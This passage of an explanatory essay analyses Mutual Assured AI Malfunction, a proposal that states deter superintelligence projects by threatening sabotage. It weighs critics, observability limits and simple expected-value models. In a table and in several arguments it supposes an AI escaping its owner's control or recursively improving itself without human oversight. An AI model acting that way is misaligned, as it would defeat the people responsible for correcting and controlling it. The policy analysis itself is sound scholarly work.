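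Further training can also make an accurate test result obsolete. The further training that produced R1 took about 5 per cent as much chip time as V3's training. An inspector who had tested V3's reasoning in December 2024 would have had to repeat the tests on R1 in January.

A state might also have an undeclared model. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At one byte each, they would fit on a single large drive, so a copy is much easier to hide than a missile, although running it for many users still takes a lot of chips. Baker and colleagues also point out that a state could obey every technical limit in an agreement and still be dangerous if the limits turned out to be the wrong ones.

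### The case for watching the largest clusters

Optimists can reply that the most powerful models still need enormous clusters of chips, which are hard to hide. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year and could be roughly 3,000 times greater by 2030 than it is today. Better algorithms have not stopped this growth because the efficiency gains are, as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote, "entirely devoted to training smarter models".

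DeepSeek later ran short of chips despite its efficient methods, which supports this view. Heim's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* forecast that Chinese models would probably match American ones within the year, but that the United States would keep an important advantage in total compute. A year after R1, DW's *Where is the US-China AI 'race' heading in 2026?* (2026) still ranked American companies ahead, as a count of chips would have suggested, although cheaper Chinese models had become popular around the world.

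A government can use a ranking to judge who is likely to have the best model. A ranking is less useful for judging whether a weaker state has reached a fixed, dangerous level of ability, such as being able to shut down a power grid. If the computing power needed to reach that level halves every eight months, a state with an eighth as many chips as the leader reaches it two years later. By then it needs about 19 megawatts instead of 150, which is hard to pick out among ordinary data centres.

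### No filter paper for superintelligence

The arrival of superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field, may be the hardest thing to observe. In his article for the Modern War Institute, Rehman calls this the problem of threshold observability. The first superintelligence is unlikely to leave anything like the radioactive filter papers of 1949, and some senior American officials refused to believe even that evidence until they saw more. Rehman expects people to recognize superintelligence gradually, perhaps after long disagreement about whether it has arrived.

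A chip count could completely miss a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI research so effectively that progress keeps accelerating without any more chips or human researchers. Satellite images would show the same buildings as before. Such an explosion happened in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations. The greatest source of uncertainty was how fast efficiency is improving, which is also what outsiders find hardest to measure.

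Scores could provide some warning, but only if the company kept releasing its best models. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also raised false alarms in 38 per cent of those in which nothing had changed. If the chance of a real acceleration were 10 per cent, an alarm would be right only about 23 per cent of the time, even if the method caught every acceleration.

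Rehman also cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity take years or decades to change a country's power. If superintelligence followed that pattern, rivals could notice its effects in industry and weapons and still have time to respond. But if it quickly produced a decisive weapon, they would have to act before they were sure it existed. Critics have raised the same difficulty about plans to deter superintelligence by threatening sabotage.

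## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: a proposed deterrent against superintelligence

A government that waits for proof that a rival has built superintelligence may by then be unable to respond. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that states will therefore sabotage such projects before they are finished, and that the threat of sabotage could keep anyone from starting one. Dan Hendrycks directs the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which both superpowers had a second-strike capability.

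### The argument for sabotage

The argument starts from the danger that one state's sole control of superintelligence would pose to others. A state with superhuman AI scientists might develop new weapons faster than others could counter them, and perhaps find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. Its rivals could not rely on a promise never to use this power. They would also be in danger if the state lost control of the AI. Either outcome would threaten their survival, so they have a strong reason to stop the state from building superintelligence.

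States also have the means, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars of hardware, housed in data centres that are too large and hot to bury easily. Most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. If every government knows that its rivals can detect and sabotage a bid for dominance, none should think a bid worth making.

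Hendrycks and his co-authors are most concerned about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. This might turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one.

The proposed responses escalate from espionage and covert interference with an AI project to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. In *Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis explains that starting with milder measures gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether those measures are enough.

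Hendrycks and his co-authors think the standoff they call mutual assured AI malfunction will arise by itself but must be maintained. They recommend that governments explain their escalation ladders to one another, build data centres far from cities, and accept some inspection. They also recommend that governments avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation.

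### Prevention instead of retaliation

Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, but sabotage under MAIM has to happen before a rival builds superintelligence, while its project still looks much like ordinary AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this sabotage to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. In Snyder's terms, the lower part of MAIM's escalation ladder is deterrence by denial, and only the wider hostilities at the top are clearly punishment.

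Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD. The Cold War stayed stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on a constant threat to strike first. Nuclear powers hide their weapons and leave their cities exposed, but MAIM would require states to leave their AI projects exposed.

MAIM also changes which state has to find the other's assets. In Waltz's account, an attacker must find every weapon in a small arsenal, and its uncertainty about whether it has done so protects the defender. Under MAIM, the deterring state must find its rival's dangerous projects, so uncertainty protects the rival instead.

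*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses part of the contrast in a formula. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than

V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the damage if this fails, and I is the cost of the attempt. Let D be 1,000 and I be 10. If π is 0.5, the prize must exceed 1,020. If the enemy hides its weapons well enough to cut π to 0.05, the prize must exceed 19,200, and waiting is clearly better.

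In the same paper's model of an AI race, waiting is unsafe because the loser has no second strike. The winner either dominates completely or loses control of its AI and ruins both sides. That result assumes that the first state to succeed takes everything. Wildeford and Delaney doubt this assumption in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, since a rival might steal the AI model or keep a working nuclear force. They also list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective and find that MAIM lacks some and may lack the rest.

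| Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|
| A launch is a clear red line | No single step in AI progress is unmistakable |
| The victim can see the attack coming | Developers may hide or disperse a project, and outsiders may misjudge its abilities |
| The victim knows who attacked | AI could imitate another state's methods |
| The means of retaliation survive | Nobody knows whether they would |
| Retaliation gets through | Sabotage may fail, or the victim may rebuild |
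| Weapons do not launch themselves | AI may escape its owner's control |
| Both sides understand the danger | Governments have not yet adopted these rules |

### What a rival could miss

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) focuses on the difficulty of detecting a rival's project in time. Arnold first argues that the chips and data centres governments would watch can be poor guides to a rival's progress, as DeepSeek-R1 showed.

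Poor evidence is more dangerous when development is fast, because a laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before foreign analysts had worked out what it meant. Development is also dispersed. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on advanced AI, some with several sites, as well as others in allied countries. China may find it easier to spy on these laboratories than the United States does to spy on Chinese firms, which have close ties to a government with few limits on surveillance at home. However, Chinese firms publish more of their models.

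Espionage can itself cause escalation. A spy who learns how advanced a rival's AI is may also learn how to copy it, so the rival cannot easily distinguish monitoring from theft. A government under threat of sabotage would also try to look weaker than it was, whereas Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet strength. Rivals who expected such deception would discount even honest reassurance.

Arnold describes two ways Washington could misjudge China's AI efforts. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and mistake this for a race to superintelligence, or it might miss a powerful new model design and do nothing. Since each side knows the other might attack on weak evidence, each may feel pressure to attack first.

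### An alarm that is wrong more often than right

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival is close to superintelligence, and that intelligence agencies raise the alarm in 80 per cent of cases when the danger is real and 10 per cent of cases when it is not. In 100 such situations, they would detect 8 of the 10 dangerous projects and raise 9 false alarms about the other 90. An alarm would therefore be right 8 times out of 17, or 47 per cent of the time.

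If a second source with the same error rates also raised the alarm, the chance of real danger would rise to 88 per cent. As with missile warnings, this figure holds only if the sources make unrelated mistakes. Two agencies that both relied on chip purchases would probably both misread the cloud-computing service. Repeated assessments also make a false alarm more likely. Analysts who assessed a harmless rival every month, with a 10 per cent chance of error each time, would have a 72 per cent chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

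Whether a 47 per cent chance of danger justifies an attack depends on the stakes. Let W be the harm the attacker would suffer, mainly through retaliation, and L the harm the attack would prevent if the project were dangerous. Assuming the attack works, it is worthwhile if the chance of danger is greater than W/L. If W is 100 and L is 200, the government needs to be more than 50 per cent sure, so a single alarm is not quite enough. If L is 2,000, it needs to be only more than 5 per cent sure. The chance was already 10 per cent before the government knew whether there would be an alarm, so it should attack unless it learns that there was none, which lowers the chance to about 2 per cent.

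In this second case, better intelligence prevents war mainly by showing that a rival is harmless. A government that believed superintelligence would mean its destruction, and could not confirm that its rival was harmless, would have a reason to attack on suspicion alone. The rival would have to guess how that government valued W and L.

### Does the threat hurt enough?

In a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that states could carry out the threat or that it would deter anyone. They argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Neither would have intelligence reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attacking. And a state that reached superintelligence before it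 was attacked might be able to block the attack. They feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia. Mazarr's later essay repeats the main points.

They also pointed out that a state which gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. A state that expects sabotage may therefore decide to try its luck. It should race if

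(1 − s) × V > K

where s is the chance that sabotage stops it, V is what it would gain by winning compared with holding back, and K is what it spends or suffers in the attempt. If V is 1,000 and K is 50, sabotage deters only if it is more than 95 per cent likely to succeed. With nuclear weapons, the very large number was the harm threatened, so deterrence could survive a great deal of doubt. Here the very large number is the prize, and doubt encourages the state that is racing.

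Sabotage is unlikely to be that reliable. Abecassis notes that developers watch a training run closely and can return to an earlier saved version if someone corrupts it. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have damaged. In war games that Abecassis took part in, the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other's projects, but this only slowed the projects and never stopped them.

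Sabotage can also require more successes than nuclear retaliation. A nuclear state needs only one of ten missiles to reach a city, but if an AI project has ten sites and could continue at any one of them, a saboteur has to disable all ten. If each attempt independently has a 90 per cent chance of success, the chance of disabling every site is only about 35 per cent. Losing nine sites would still cause a serious delay, and today's largest projects might not be able to continue at one site. But developers who expect sabotage have a reason to spread their work across more sites.

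The threat becomes much stronger if sabotage may lead to war. If the risk of war raised K to 500, sabotage would need only a better than 50 per cent chance of success to deter the state. The state would then hold back largely because it feared war, and Abecassis considers this a less stable form of deterrence than denial.

### The defenders' reply

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics often blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could lead to miscalculation, but say this would happen without MAIM too, and that clear escalation ladders and inspections would reduce the risk. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes a race without threats would be safe, but it does not show that states could see each other's projects well enough for the threats to deter.

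On motives, they point out that spies and cyber forces already watch rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when much less is at stake. They expect ideas about legitimate self-defence to change as governments understand the danger, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. In their view, the state that seeks total dominance is the aggressor, and sabotage is a proportionate response.

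Their answer about speed depends on the forecast that a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which they say is what most projections show. Abecassis worries that it could take only days or weeks. Suppose analysts get one good look at a rival's project each month and recognise a recursion 80 per cent of the time. If each look were independent, they would have a 99 per cent chance of noticing a recursion that lasted three months. If it lasted only two weeks, there would be an even chance of a look falling within it, and the chance of noticing would be 40 per cent.

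Critics also say MAIM has no clear red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja propose one, using a huge fleet of AIs to design the next generation without human help. But developers may approach full automation gradually. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says the early stages of an intelligence explosion may already be visible, because AI coding agents have become so important to AI engineering. A rival that wanted to act only at full automation would have to judge how much human researchers still contributed.

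Hendrycks and Khoja add that a red line can deter without being precise. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. The example also counts against MAIM, because if vague nuclear threats protect such infrastructure, they may protect AI projects from sabotage too. Wildeford and Delaney cite a similar warning in the 2018 American nuclear policy review as a reason why China might not dare to sabotage American data centres.

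Their answer on attribution is partly right. MAIM does not require the victim to know who carried out the sabotage, because the damage sets its project back either way. But they also say that if other communication fails, early acts of sabotage can themselves tell a rival that it has crossed a line. That works only if the rival recognises the sabotage and understands the reason for it. Iran did not recognise Stuxnet as an attack at first, so it could not have taken it as a warning. A government therefore has to choose between hiding its part in an attack and using the attack as a warning.

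Hendrycks and Khoja answer the objection that a determined state would race anyway by lowering the standard of success. They argue that MAIM could still slow such a state by making it spend money on protection, and could steer developers towards less dangerous methods. If the state ignored every warning, others would at least know its intentions. MAIM also has to last only until states can build a more stable system with better verification. The point about less dangerous methods partly answers the RAND commentary, because a state that gives up only recursion keeps the rest of its AI programme. This makes V smaller in the inequality.

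They expect verification to grow out of deterrence, since governments would not open their data centres without a strong reason. Abecassis finds this circular. A state that threatens sabotage to obtain inspections must already be able to tell when its rival has crossed a line, but it needs the inspections to find that out. Espionage could provide this information while laboratories remain easy to spy on, but not after they improve their security.

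When evidence about a rival is poor, the defence of MAIM relies on the claim that risk alone deters, because a government that cannot tell when its rivals would attack should keep well away from anything that might provoke them. Brodie made a similar argument about nuclear retaliation, but his attacker risked losing its cities. A state that defies MAIM mainly risks a delay to its AI project, unless the sabotage leads to war, and fear of that war would also restrain the saboteur.

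### Racing, restraint and resilience

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) cite the danger of preventive war as a reason not to race at all. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most competent people at every mental task.) They present the case for racing as a game between two states. If both hold back, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would do better if they both held back than if both raced.

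Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture because it leaves out risks such as war and loss of control, and because winning may not bring complete domination. They favour international cooperation, perhaps with "carefully crafted deterrence measures". They warn against reading much into the exact scores, but the scores can illustrate what deterrence might add. If expected sabotage lowered the score for racing by 1.5 points, a state racing alone would get 2.5, less than the 3 it gets if both hold back. If both raced, each would get 0.5, still more than it would get by holding back alone. Each state would then want to do whatever the other did, so restraint would last only while each could see that the other was holding back.

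In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Wildeford's co-author Delaney roughly estimated a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gave a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 per cent chance that all three happen. The figures are personal judgements, but they show that a series of fairly likely steps can be unlikely overall.

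Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, were also doubtful. They note that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, so two governments could reach very different conclusions about who is ahead. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something apparently harmless, especially while many leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think war would become much more likely if a rival's AI were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion. Better observation would then prevent attacks on harmless projects and make attacks on dangerous ones more likely.

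Two members of the RAND team have since proposed alternatives that rely on resilience. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI. Both countries would keep investing so that neither fell far behind, and would disperse, hide and protect their AI systems. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend making the AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

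These plans would restore something like the Cold War's protected forces, and a state that expects sabotage to fail has less reason to try it. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so no state suddenly gains complete dominance. If that is wrong, resilience would protect the most dangerous project along with all the others. Mazarr also wants each side to know more about the other's AI while both do more to hide it, and these aims are in tension.

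### Whom MAIM would protect

To take part in MAIM, a state must be able to find a rival's most important AI projects, damage them, and survive the response. The United States and China come closest. Russia is far behind in AI but has capable spies, hackers and missiles. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* predicts that Vladimir Putin will threaten sabotage because he has "little chance of obtaining the technology first". Delaney agrees that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, since China can hope to catch up. If such threats worked, MAIM would let a country with weak AI restrain the leader. But Hendrycks and Khoja warn that such a country might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

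A small state without nuclear weapons would be in a much weaker position. It might manage some hacking or covert sabotage, but it could not credibly threaten to escalate against a country that could invade it. It would also have to watch many foreign laboratories at once, which Arnold thinks may be too difficult even for the American and Chinese intelligence services. Hendrycks and his co-authors do not intend such states to deter rivals on their own. Their strategy includes controls to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and rogue states.

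Small states might still benefit if the great powers prevented one another from gaining a monopoly. But in the best version of MAIM, according to Delaney, the United States and China slowly develop superintelligence together. That would protect them from each other, but a country that couldn't sabotage either of them would have to trust both.

Even Russia may not need MAIM. Rendall and colleagues note that Fearon expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. If Fearon is right, any state with a secure nuclear arsenal could deter a rival with superintelligence from attacking it, without having to find or destroy the rival's data centres. If he is wrong, nuclear states would need another defence, but their threats of sabotage would be believable only until the rival learned to disarm them. A state without nuclear weapons would have neither a nuclear deterrent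 nor a believable threat of sabotage to protect it.
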